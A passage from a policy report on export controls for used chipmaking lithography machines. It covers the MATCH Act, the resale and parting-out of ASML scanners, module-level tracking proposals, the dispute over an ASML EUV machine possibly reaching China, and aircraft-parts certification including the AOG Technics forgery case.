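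Export controls can also miss unlisted buyers. A rule that names specific companies does not automatically cover a new one, and a used scanner may pass through several companies before someone installs it. The Center for a New American Security's December 2025 warning about such transfers is the part of the main policy reports most directly relevant to resale.

The House Select Committee's October 2025 report called for broad bans on selling chipmaking equipment to China in place of narrow bans on particular chipmakers. It relied on the five big toolmakers' own sales and customers, so it covers new equipment much more than used. Its findings on ownership matter for both, because when one state agency owns several chipmakers, a licence that names only the first to receive a machine gives little assurance about which one will be using it in five years. In testimony to the House in November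 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for wider controls on equipment and components, but he too was mainly concerned with what the original makers supply.

Not every unlisted buyer should be treated as a suspect. Carmakers, appliance makers and power companies all need older chips, and a company making 40 nm chips may have an ordinary use for an immersion scanner. The American Enterprise Institute proposes a countrywide presumption of denial, under which officials would refuse licences for China by default. They would no longer have to guess which buyers are honest, but they would refuse honest buyers too. The institute says its limits would spare machines that cannot make advanced chips. However, no technical limit could allow an older immersion machine in a 40 nm fab while blocking the same machine in a hidden fab.

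Export controls differ between countries, which gives sellers a choice of route. The Select Committee found that these differences had allowed foreign toolmakers to sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. Resellers of used machines can exploit the same differences more easily, because a used machine may ship from anywhere that has had a fab. Aligning the Dutch, Japanese and American rules would cover the countries that build lithography machines, but companies in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore would still have plenty of machines to resell.

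The exporter carries most of the legal responsibility for a resale, and brokers have few duties of their own. Under EU law, a broker in Amsterdam who arranges the sale of a listed machine from Korea to China needs permission only in narrow cases, mainly when it knows, or an authority has told it, that the machine may be for weapons or military use. Outside those cases, if the broker never owns the machine or brings it to Europe, no one has to tell a European authority about the sale, even though the broker may be the only company that knows both the first seller and the final buyer.

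### What the MATCH Act would change

In April 2026, a bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that addresses some of these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported at the time that the bill would ban exports of DUV machines to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by law, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to their equipment.

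The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised version for a committee meeting on 22 April. This revision, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lengthens the deadline to 240 days and would let officials extend it once by up to 60 days. News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days.

The revised text does not distinguish new machines from used ones. It covers any "applicable item", which includes foreign goods with any controlled American content and foreign goods containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every lithography machine contains such chips. A scanner from 2008 would get no exemption for its age, and a new owner could not avoid the rule by replacing a few American parts.

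The bill also covers machines that meet the main American test for immersion equipment, whatever their overlay. Older immersion scanners would therefore face the same presumption of denial as newer ones. This is close to the most practical tracking rule for a treaty.

Of the three examples, the bill would change the Korean sale most. The XT:1950Hi would need a licence for any destination in China, which officials would refuse by default. The general ban would still not cover the German dry machine. But the bill would restrict sales of every applicable item, including dry and i-line machines, to "key" facilities. These are advanced chip factories, certain named companies and Chinese makers of chip equipment. Officials could also add dry machines to the general ban if they found that China did not make comparable ones in high volume.

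The sale inside China would also need a licence, because the bill's countrywide controls include in-country transfers. The bill exempts deliveries to existing plants that remain under foreign ownership, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. If Samsung sold a scanner from Xi'an to a Chinese company, the exemption would no longer apply. But the bill gives American officials no new way to discover such sales, and a Chinese seller that does no business with the United States would have little to lose by ignoring the rule.

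Some of the bill's wording fits equipment makers better than the second-hand trade. If diplomacy fails, the bill extends American controls to equipment leaving countries of concern and "allied supplier" countries that have not adopted matching controls. It defines an allied supplier as a country that produces the listed equipment or components, so a country that resells many scanners but makes none of these items might not count. The sponsors probably did not intend this gap, because another clause requires officials to certify that all exports of the listed equipment to China need a licence.

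The bill also requires the Commerce Department to write to the heads of companies that produce the equipment to explain their new obligations. It does not require letters to brokers, leasing companies or auction houses. Those firms would still have to obey the rules, but many are small and may have no export lawyer. The main penalty, losing access to American technology, would be ruinous for ASML but could matter much less to a dealer with a stock of old machines.

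The deadline could encourage resales. At current waiting times, a Chinese company that ordered a new machine the day the bill passed would probably not receive it within 240 days, but a dealer with a used scanner in stock could ship it within weeks. The revised text mentions the danger of stockpiling in its clause on extensions, but the measures it calls for come only after the countdown to the main deadline has begun.

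Servicing may matter more than sales because so many machines are already in China. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to. The bill would require a licence for this servicing, which it defines to include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishment, software updates and training. A used machine needs most of these before it can print wafers for a new owner. Some experts told ChinaTalk that machines in China's most advanced fabs would stop working within a year without this support.

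ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop if ASML had to leave. ASML's field engineers in China are mostly local, and Chinese companies could hire them. Replacement parts, especially lasers, would be harder to find than engineers, although a Chinese supplier might provide some. ChinaTalk thinks losing working ASML machines could still set back advanced chipmaking in China for several years.

A servicing ban would make machines harder to trace. If local engineers took over the work, ASML would lose track of the machines, and so would any government that relied on ASML's records. A licensing system that allowed maintenance in exchange for confirming each machine's serial number and location would preserve this information, although it would also help Chinese fabs keep running. The bill does not propose such a system.

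### Objections, and the position in December 2026

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding the matter for it. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party owns the outlet, which strongly opposes the bill, but the Dutch and European objections it quotes match other reports.

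Their resistance has a precedent. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, a similar revolt is less likely over chips, because negotiations with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years and the bill threatens particular companies more than their countries' security. If one did happen, tracing would become harder, because the best records of ASML machines are in the Netherlands and a Dutch government in open dispute with Washington would be less willing to share them.

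The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, Stanciuc reports, and ASML expects the share to be about 20% in 2026. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

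These losses would come almost entirely from new machines and servicing. ASML sells few used machines, and most of them are probably too coarse to fall under the bill's general ban. A narrower law that covered only the resale of immersion machines would therefore avoid most of the financial objection, but not the objection about sovereignty. If the law required sellers to report each resale rather than get permission for it, lawful buyers could also keep making older chips.

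Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly argue that Chinese buyers respond to export controls by choosing or developing products without American technology. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the MATCH Act's main targets, so the act could give Chinese buyers the same reason to avoid Dutch and Japanese equipment.

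Dassen has an obvious interest in continued sales, but the argument is plausible, and China is already working on its own immersion scanners. It is less clear how far the argument applies to used machines. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an old ASML scanner may well try a domestic one, giving its maker revenue and experience. But new sales were much larger than used ones in the early 2020s, so ending resales alone would probably have a small effect. Over time, successful Chinese production would also make records of used foreign machines less useful, because a hidden fab would no longer need to buy foreign ones.

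ChinaTalk argues for the bill on the grounds that years of negotiation have failed to align allied rules, and that American companies have lost business while foreign competitors continued to serve the same fabs. It also says the bill would make American controls almost impossible to change, but the revised House text would expire after five years. A lithography machine can run for 30 years, so one that was illegal to resell to China in 2027 might be legal to resell in 2032, unless Congress renewed the law or other rules still applied.

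The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate version went to the Banking Committee. Supporters want to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to take up in December. Sjoerdsma said in late November that its passage was not certain. The Dutch parliament had written to American lawmakers, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The existing rules still apply, so a dealer in Seoul with an old immersion scanner can probably sell it to an unlisted Chinese company without seeking permission.

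## Accounting for machines broken up for parts

A dealer can sell an old immersion scanner whole or in parts. The lens, wafer stages, laser and sensors each have buyers, often companies that want to repair or improve a scanner they already own. An inspector who later found the frame in a scrapyard could match its serial number to a sales record, but would still have to find out where the other parts went.

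### The trade in parts

Some advertisements for machines offer only parts. CAE Online's *Used ASML 5500 / 60 #9092942 for sale* describes a 1992 stepper as a "parts machine", consisting of a frame, a projection lens, a level sensor and a few other units. Moov lists a PAS 5500/300C under steppers and scanners, but the seller offers only the lens unit, cables and panels. Counting these listings as whole machines would overstate how many are for sale.

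Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN AT:1100* page lists a dry 193 nm scanner with the description "No HDD and Cymer ASML did the de-install". The seller probably means that the hard disk and the Cymer laser are missing and that ASML dismantled the machine. If so, ASML knows that the scanner left its fab, but the laser's location is unknown.

Breaking up a machine can make commercial sense. For example, the AT1250 on Infineon's *Manufacturer* page is missing its wafer stage, which a second AT1250 with a different fault could supply. Smaller parts are even harder to trace. Semiconductor Spares sells a light source for the XT:1250 that fits in an 18-inch box and weighs about 9 kg packed. The seller identifies it by an ASML part number, which every copy of the part shares, and warns that when it has several in stock, the serial number may differ from the one pictured.

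Russian customs records provide the best evidence of where parts go. Sterling's *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* reports that the Dutch newspaper saw records of 170 imports of PAS 5500 parts in 2022 and 2023, despite European sanctions. Russian trading firms bought the parts through Chinese middlemen, whom Trouw could not trace. Reuters could not independently verify the story, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) uses customs declarations and company registers to describe a similar trade. Owners around the world were dismantling obsolete machines and selling the parts on sites such as eBay.

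According to Ukrainska Pravda, Western governments sanctioned one Russian importer, AK Microtech, in July 2023. A second company, Krafttek, was declaring ASML equipment by August. By late December it had declared 16 types of item and imported $1.8 million worth. It declared one type as "drinking water purification equipment", which a customs officer looking for lithography parts would probably ignore. These records show the importer and roughly what the goods were, but not which machine a part came from.

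ASML told Ukrainska Pravda that it sells complete systems and not individual parts. It presumably meant on the open market, because Sterling notes that ASML also makes spare parts and sells them to accredited owners. The Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML about five shipments to Chinese customers that the broadcaster believed had links to the defence industry. ASML replied that the shipments contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no export licence. An investigator would therefore find no licence application for them.

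### Which modules matter

A DUV machine has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen major groups, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Only some of them have much effect on what the machine can do. The table lists the main ones in the NXT:2050i, with the suppliers Raaijmakers names.

| Module | Supplier | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | Zeiss | Resolution and overlay |
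| Laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Speed and smoothness of printed lines |
| Wafer stages | VDL, Kyocera | Overlay and speed |
| Wafer table, which holds the wafer flat | Berliner Glas | Overlay and focus |
| Mask stage | ASML | Overlay and speed |
| Alignment and level sensors | Not named | Overlay and focus |
| Immersion hood, which contains the water | AAE | Defects and speed |

The NXT:1980Di already has the same resolution as its successors, so a newer lens would not make it print finer lines. The successors' better overlay and speed come from several modules together. The NXT:2050i has stiffer, better damped wafer stages, which more than halved the overlay errors caused by stage movement, according to Raaijmakers.

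Its sensors also work faster. The NXT:2000i measured 28 alignment marks on each wafer while processing 275 wafers an hour. At 295 wafers an hour, it would have had time for only 20, but ASML redesigned the measurements so that the NXT:2050i could measure 55. With more marks, the machine can measure how each wafer has warped more accurately and correct for it.

Some of these improvements can be moved to an older machine. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page describes a modular design that allows upgrades from earlier generations, and in 2015 ASML was already offering an extra alignment sensor as an add-on for the NXT:1980Di. A module can also be improved without its serial number changing. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* page, the alignment sensor normally measures with fewer than 12 colours of light but can later be upgraded to 12. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page lists the change from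 4 colours to 12 among the improvements that together cut single-machine overlay by up to 10%. A register of modules would therefore need to record each module's version as well as its serial number.

The lens is probably the easiest module to recognise individually. No two lenses have quite the same optical errors, and sellers sometimes publish the measurements. CAE Online's *Used ASML XT 760F #9305673 for sale* lists a 2006 scanner's measured errors beside the permitted limits, including one of −5.96 nm that is outside its limit of 4 nm. An inspector with an earlier set of measurements might recognise the lens even if somebody had removed its label. The match would only be approximate, because engineers can adjust lens elements. Measuring the errors also requires a working machine.

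Paper records would be more reliable. When Zeiss builds a supplier's parts into lenses or other products before approving the part for series production, it requires the supplier to provide certificates that make the individual parts traceable (Zeiss, 2024). A company that keeps such detailed records almost certainly knows which finished lenses it sent to ASML. Sellers on the used market give less detail. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1950Hi*, an entry for an immersion scanner, lists the type of Zeiss lens but adds "or equivalent" and gives no lens number in its specifications.

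The laser is also a separate product from another company, Cymer or Gigaphoton, which should have its sales and service history. Stages and large sensors probably have serial numbers too, as expensive industrial assemblies usually do, but outsiders rarely see those numbers.

The lens and laser are also the hardest modules to replace with new Chinese ones. TNW reports that they are the two component groups in which China lags. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said that building a light source is easy but making one run stably at high power is difficult.

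### Upgrades to scanners already in China

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had used second-hand components to improve ASML scanners, notably the NXT:1980i. According to Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), a summary of the report, the fabs bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors abroad and shipped them to China, where outside engineers installed them. The upgrades made overlay more accurate and increased the output of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China and that the engineers included former lithography specialists.

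ASML is still allowed to maintain these machines, but the reported rules bar it from improving their overlay or raising their throughput by more than 1%. That is fewer than three extra wafers an hour for a scanner that processes 275. ASML responded that it "fully complies with all applicable laws and regulations" and does not support upgrades beyond what the law permits. Its response addresses whether ASML did the work, but not whether other engineers did.

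The newspaper's account depends on unnamed sources, described as "people familiar with the matter" in the opening paragraph that OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* reproduces. The summaries give neither the number of upgraded scanners nor overlay measurements from before and after the upgrades. SMIC and Huawei both run 7 nm production lines on older ASML machines, but it is unclear whether both obtained the full set of parts.

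The upgrades are technically plausible, because ASML used to sell similar ones. They could also be valuable, since better stages and sensors might bring the NXT:1980Di's matched overlay of 2.5 nm close to the 1.9 nm that ASML required for a 5 nm process. However, none of these accounts includes evidence that this has happened.

An inspector might have trouble recognising an upgrade even when looking at the parts. Wafer stages and tables wear out, so a stage in a crate could be for an ordinary repair. Tom's Hardware points out that it is difficult to tell a like-for-like replacement from an improvement, particularly when the original maker isn't doing the work. The inspector would need the number and version of both the old and new stages.

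Fitting a module from another machine takes skill. In the NXT:2050i, encoders on the wafer stage measure its position against plates on the frame that holds the lens, so an engineer who changes the stage has to calibrate it against the rest of the machine and may also need different software. The American Enterprise Institute notes that a US rule of December 2024 restricted licences for software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning, but adds that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own tools.

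### Used parts in Chinese-built machines

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

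| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines | Two unnamed people |
| The prototype contains restricted Nikon and Canon components | One of those people and another unnamed source |
| Intermediaries sometimes masked the buyer | Unnamed people |
| About 100 graduates take apart and copy EUV and DUV components | Unnamed people |
| Sellers in China auctioned older ASML equipment as late as October 2025 | Auction listings |
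| A team led by a former ASML light-source chief filed eight EUV patents in 18 months | Patent filings |
| ASML won an $845 million judgment over trade secrets against a former engineer | Court documents |

The documents make the story more believable because they show that used equipment was on sale and that China had recruited people with relevant knowledge, but none connects a particular part to the prototype. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

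ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Any salvaged EUV parts must therefore have come from abroad or through some indirect route. However, the "older ASML machines" may have been DUV machines. Their lenses would have been of little use in the prototype, because EUV machines use mirrors instead, but the engineers might have used stage parts, sensors or electronics. A register limited to lenses would not include those parts.

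The project struggled most to obtain the optics. According to Reuters' sources, its prototype is far behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers could not get optical systems like those from Zeiss.

TNW, summarising the Financial Times, reports that a DUV machine built by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, according to two people familiar with the matter. Zeiss said it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders said such lenses were available on the secondary market in China. Yuliangsheng expected to build 12 machines by the end of 2026. If each one needed a second-hand Zeiss lens, the company would have to find 12 old scanners to take apart, or 12 spare lenses.

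That would be less than 1% of ASML's immersion fleet, so the missing lenses would be hard to notice. A register covering only ASML, Nikon and Canon machines would also omit the Chinese machines that received the lenses. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a group led by Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass production of immersion machines, with deliveries planned for that year. TNW notes conflicting accounts of how Aishengna and Yuliangsheng are related, so it is unclear whether these machines are separate from Yuliangsheng's.

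### Two scanners dismantled to improve a third

Suppose a fab owns scanner A, an NXT:1980Di. A dealer in another country buys two surplus NXT:2000i scanners, B and C, and takes them apart. B's stages are in better condition than C's, but C's lens and alignment sensor are in better condition than B's. The fab buys the better modules and has independent engineers install them in A. It then puts A's old modules up for sale.

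A register of whole machines would show three scanners before the work and one afterwards, so production capacity would seem to have fallen by two thirds. The register would still list A as an NXT:1980Di at the same address, and would list B and C as scrapped.

A register of modules would give a very different result:

| Module | Fitted in A before | Fitted in A afterwards | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
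| Frame | A's | A's | B's and C's |
| Pair of wafer stages | A's | B's | A's and C's |
| Projection lens | A's | C's | A's and B's |
| Alignment sensor | A's | C's | A's and B's |
| Laser | A's | A's | B's and C's |

A is now a better machine than its model name suggests, and the last column lists two of everything. Nobody has destroyed any of the main modules. A company with enough skill and the remaining small parts could try to build two more scanners from them, although they might perform poorly. A small hidden fab would need at least two scanners, so the two machines that the first register had written off could be enough to equip it.

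Nikon already assembles complete machines from the usable units of many old ones, so a hidden fab might be able to do the same. It would have to find substitutes for Nikon's drawings, software and engineers.

### Proof of scrapping

An owner's statement that B no longer exists would be weak evidence. So would its type plate or an invoice from a scrap-metal dealer, who may have received only the frame and panels. Even a module that looks intact may be missing parts. For example, the lamp house in CAE Online's 1992 parts machine was missing its shutter motor and some of its lenses.

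For B and C, an inspector should record the serial numbers of the lens, stages, laser and main sensors before dismantling starts. The dealer would then have to show where each one went. A module could go into a registered machine or into storage that inspectors can visit. If the dealer said it was scrap, the inspector would need to check that the serial number matched and that the housing still held all its parts, then watch someone break the lens elements or cut up the stage. Photographs might be enough for a worn sensor, but a lens that could be used in another scanner would justify a visit.

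Lenses would allow a further check, because their number should balance:

$$\text{lenses made} = \text{in machines} + \text{in recorded storage} + \text{destroyed before an inspector}$$

If the right-hand side is smaller, lenses are missing. For ASML's machines, Zeiss's sales records and ASML's purchase records should show the same total number of lenses, including spares. Nikon would have to provide its own figures. The check would work less well for small sensors, since there are more of them and service engineers replace them more often.

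Tracking one lens, two wafer stages and a laser for each of ASML's 1,300 immersion scanners would mean following 5,200 modules. Tracking only the lenses would mean following 1,300 modules and adding one number to each machine's record. A full inventory of a machine's modules could wait until somebody dismantled or rebuilt it. If immersion scanners last 30 years on average, about 43 a year would eventually reach the end of their lives.

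### Whether whole machines should come first

The American Enterprise Institute accepts that China could buy restricted components separately and assemble them at home. It proposes controlling complete machines first and components later, because assembling a machine from parts is much harder and slower than buying a whole one. The Dutch government has told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Dutch licensing already covers servicing and specific spare parts for some less advanced machines.

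The EUV prototype supports the institute's argument. It was part of a six-year government effort that involved thousands of engineers, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains why having the parts is not enough. Engineers can learn from them how a component works and why its designers made certain choices, but not how to integrate or maintain a whole machine. Having the parts also doesn't give them access to ASML's suppliers. The Shenzhen project obtained some of the missing knowledge by hiring former ASML engineers. Reuters' sources said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them.

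The institute's comparison between building a scanner and buying one doesn't apply to the NXT:1980i upgrades, because the fabs already had complete, working scanners and the engineers only had to replace some modules and recalibrate the machines. China has several hundred immersion scanners that fabs could improve in this way, and controls on selling complete machines would not stop these upgrades. Yuliangsheng's machine is an intermediate case, since the company had to design a scanner but apparently did not have to make its most difficult module.

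Whole machines should still come first in the search for hidden fabs, because a fab starting with nothing could install two or three complete scanners much more easily than it could build them from parts. But recording modules shouldn't wait, because each machine broken up in the meantime would put more unrecorded lenses and stages on the market. Adding the lens number to each machine's record would take little effort and would at least show when a lens had moved. It would not account for the lenses reportedly already for sale in China. Zeiss and ASML could work out how many are missing, but only after inspectors had checked every machine that should still have one.

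## How well EUV machines, aircraft parts and machine tools are traced

Nobody keeps a full record of used DUV machines as they change hands, but companies do something similar for other valuable equipment. ASML keeps count of its EUV machines, airlines keep papers for their engine parts, and Japanese manufacturers fit some machine tools with a lock that stops them working after a move. All three systems have faced accusations or fraud, so their weaknesses are fairly well known.

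### The EUV machine that may have reached China

In April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Hawkins and Leonard made the talks public on 19 June in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to China, so even one machine there would be among the biggest known breaches of the export controls.

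Other senior American officials, speaking anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had sent China special gear for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in one. They would not show Bloomberg the evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine. They also declined to comment when Bloomberg asked why the government had not punished anyone if it had such evidence.

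ASML said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", in a statement quoted in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri. The two sides may disagree less about components than they seem to, because a vacuum pump that suits several kinds of equipment could go into an EUV machine without having been designed for one. The transport gear is harder to explain this way, because it presumably has few other uses. Shipping papers could settle that point, but neither side has published any.

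ASML wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. It reported 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China.

Any investigation would fall to Dutch customs. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said on the day of the Bloomberg report that his government had not started one, and repeated this on 2 July in an interview for The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* An internal note of 3 July, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), calls the claims "geruchten" (rumours). A week later, Sjoerdsma told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that the authorities had no reason for enforcement action at that time. He would not say whether the United States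 had shared any information, so outsiders can't tell whether the Dutch government had seen the American evidence and found it weak, or had never seen it. ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none.

Some people briefed on the US allegation that an advanced ASML machine had reached China told The Economist that the claim was "unverified" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some believed that components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

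The dispute seems to have faded without a result. On 2 December, 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reported that Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, still said the company knew where every EUV machine was and how it was running. No evidence against his claim appears to have become public since June. It looks unlikely that a complete machine is in China, but the public evidence can't rule out that components are there.

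### Why ASML could count its EUV machines

Bloomberg wrote that ASML was trying to prove a negative. That is usually impossible, but not when somebody knows how many of a thing exist. To show that no EUV machine is in China, ASML needs to show that all of them are somewhere else:

$$314\ \text{in operation} + 26\ \text{decommissioned} = 340\ \text{made}$$

The Economist gives the same total for all the EUV machines ASML has produced. No other company sells them, so ASML's list should include every machine. Investigators could also check the total against ASML's published sales and the number of mirror sets Zeiss has supplied.

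The sum does not seem to include a category for machines that are still being delivered or installed, which are neither in operation nor decommissioned. ASML is always building and delivering EUV machines, so there should be some of these on any given day. Perhaps ASML counted them as operating, or counted only machines that customers had accepted. An inspector would want to know which, because a machine is easier to divert in transit than after installation.

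ASML is confident about where the machines are partly because of their size. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML ships them in large cargo planes (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). They then need extensive installation and calibration. According to ASML's document, customers cannot remove or relocate a machine without the company's help because it needs special handling.

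ASML also monitors the machines online, and says it can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection. A lost connection would not show where a machine had gone, and a power cut or network fault could also cause one. But EUV machines need constant upkeep by ASML's own staff, so an engineer would soon notice if one was missing. The owner would also struggle to keep it running elsewhere without them.

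TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) concludes from this that the machines in effect stay under ASML's oversight throughout their working lives. The 26 decommissioned machines are the weak point, because presumably nobody monitors them online or services them. ASML says it knows where they are, but the published accounts don't say whether they are intact, in storage or in pieces. If owners have dismantled some of them, ASML may know where the frame is but not where every mirror and stage went. That matters because the Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines.

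The count also comes entirely from ASML, which produced it to defend itself. Apparently no outsider has audited it, although an audit would be manageable. Inspectors checking ten machines a week would finish in 34 weeks, or sooner if they checked all the machines in a fab on one visit.

### Which of these conditions fail for DUV machines

The table compares EUV machines with immersion DUV machines.

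| Condition | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | ASML | ASML, Nikon and Chinese companies |
| Number | 340 made | More than 1,300 from ASML in the field |
| In China | None, according to ASML | Several hundred |
| Servicing | Constant, by ASML staff | About every six months, often by ASML |
| Moving one | Only with ASML's help, according to ASML | Independent contractors can do it |
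| Resale | No visible open market | Makers, brokers, banks and auctions |

The number of makers is less of a problem than it seems. Fouquet says that ASML has had nearly 100% of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years. He is an interested party, and his boast leaves little room for Nikon and Canon, which have also sold machines there. But if the claim is roughly true of immersion machines, ASML's files should cover most of those in China, including ones that arrived second-hand.

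Chinese production will make ASML's records less complete, because they would not include the Chinese machines. In *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sterling reports a plan to build five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If those 25 matched ASML's machines, they could equip six to twelve small hidden fabs at two to four machines each. They will almost certainly be slower and less accurate at first, so they would equip fewer fabs than that.

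ASML presumably also knows how many immersion scanners it has built, but it is harder to know where they are now, because a new owner may never contact the company. Without ASML's support, an EUV machine would probably stop working soon, but a DUV machine might run for years on independent repairs and second-hand parts.

The large number of immersion scanners in China also makes suspicion harder to act on. A single EUV machine in Shenzhen would prove a violation. An immersion scanner there would usually be legal, so an investigator would have to identify it and find out who had owned it and whether its present owner was allowed to have it. The quality of Chinese chips does little to show whether a violation has occurred. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that American concern about EUV might reflect how well Chinese engineers now use older equipment, rather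 than any failure by ASML to follow the rules.

### Certificates for aircraft parts

Aircraft parts are closer to used DUV machines in that many companies buy and sell them. No single manufacturer could track them all, so the documents travel with the parts.

The basic document for tracing an aircraft part is the authorised release certificate. A manufacturer or repair shop approved by an aviation regulator signs it to declare that the part meets its design and is fit to install. The certificate gives the part number, a serial or batch number where there is one, and the work done. The airline keeps it with its maintenance records, so if the part later proves faulty, the airline can find which engine it is in and who supplied it.

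Some parts need a longer history. A turbine disc spins so fast that if it breaks, the engine casing may not contain the pieces. The manufacturer therefore limits how many flights the disc can make, and airlines must retire it at that limit even if it looks perfect. Buyers usually want "back-to-birth" records, which account for every flight since manufacture.

Suppose a disc has a limit of 20,000 flights. It made 8,000 in its first engine and 7,500 in its second, so

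$$20{,}000 - (8{,}000 + 7{,}500) = 4{,}500\ \text{flights left}$$

If the first owner's papers are missing, nobody can do this sum. The disc may well have thousands of safe flights left, but an airline can't show this, so the disc is worth little more than scrap. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to keep the papers and to demand them from the seller, which means no regulator has to track the disc from country to country.

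### The AOG Technics forgeries

The certificates protect much less well against forgers. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran AOG Technics, a British parts trader, from a home office in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023 it sold more than 60,000 engine parts worth £6.9 million, or about 1,100 parts a month, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. The SFO puts the whole fraud at £39.3 million, which presumably includes losses well beyond the price of the parts.

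The parts averaged about £115 each, so few of them can have been turbine discs. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) says that Zamora sold many of them in bulk to airlines and repair shops. The case therefore tested release certificates much more than back-to-birth records. Buyers may check the certificate for a bag of small parts far less carefully than they would check a disc's full history.

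Zamora doctored genuine certificates, invented employees and wrote false memos, according to LexisNexis' *SFO secures prison sentence for aircraft engine parts fraud*. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, an engine that powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. In *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, Picken (2026) listed falsehoods about the parts' origin, provenance, condition and status. Some of the parts may have been sound, but without true records their buyers could not tell and could not legally use them.

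An engineer at TAP, the Portuguese airline, helped to expose the fraud, which had depended on nobody asking the supposed signatories of certificates whether they had signed them. It collapsed when Safran, the French company that makes the CFM56 engine jointly with General Electric, identified a certificate as fake. Regulators could then act within weeks. Britain and the EU warned airlines, repair shops and distributors on 4 August 2023, and the United States did the same on 21 September, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd*. Airlines around the world then had to ground aircraft.

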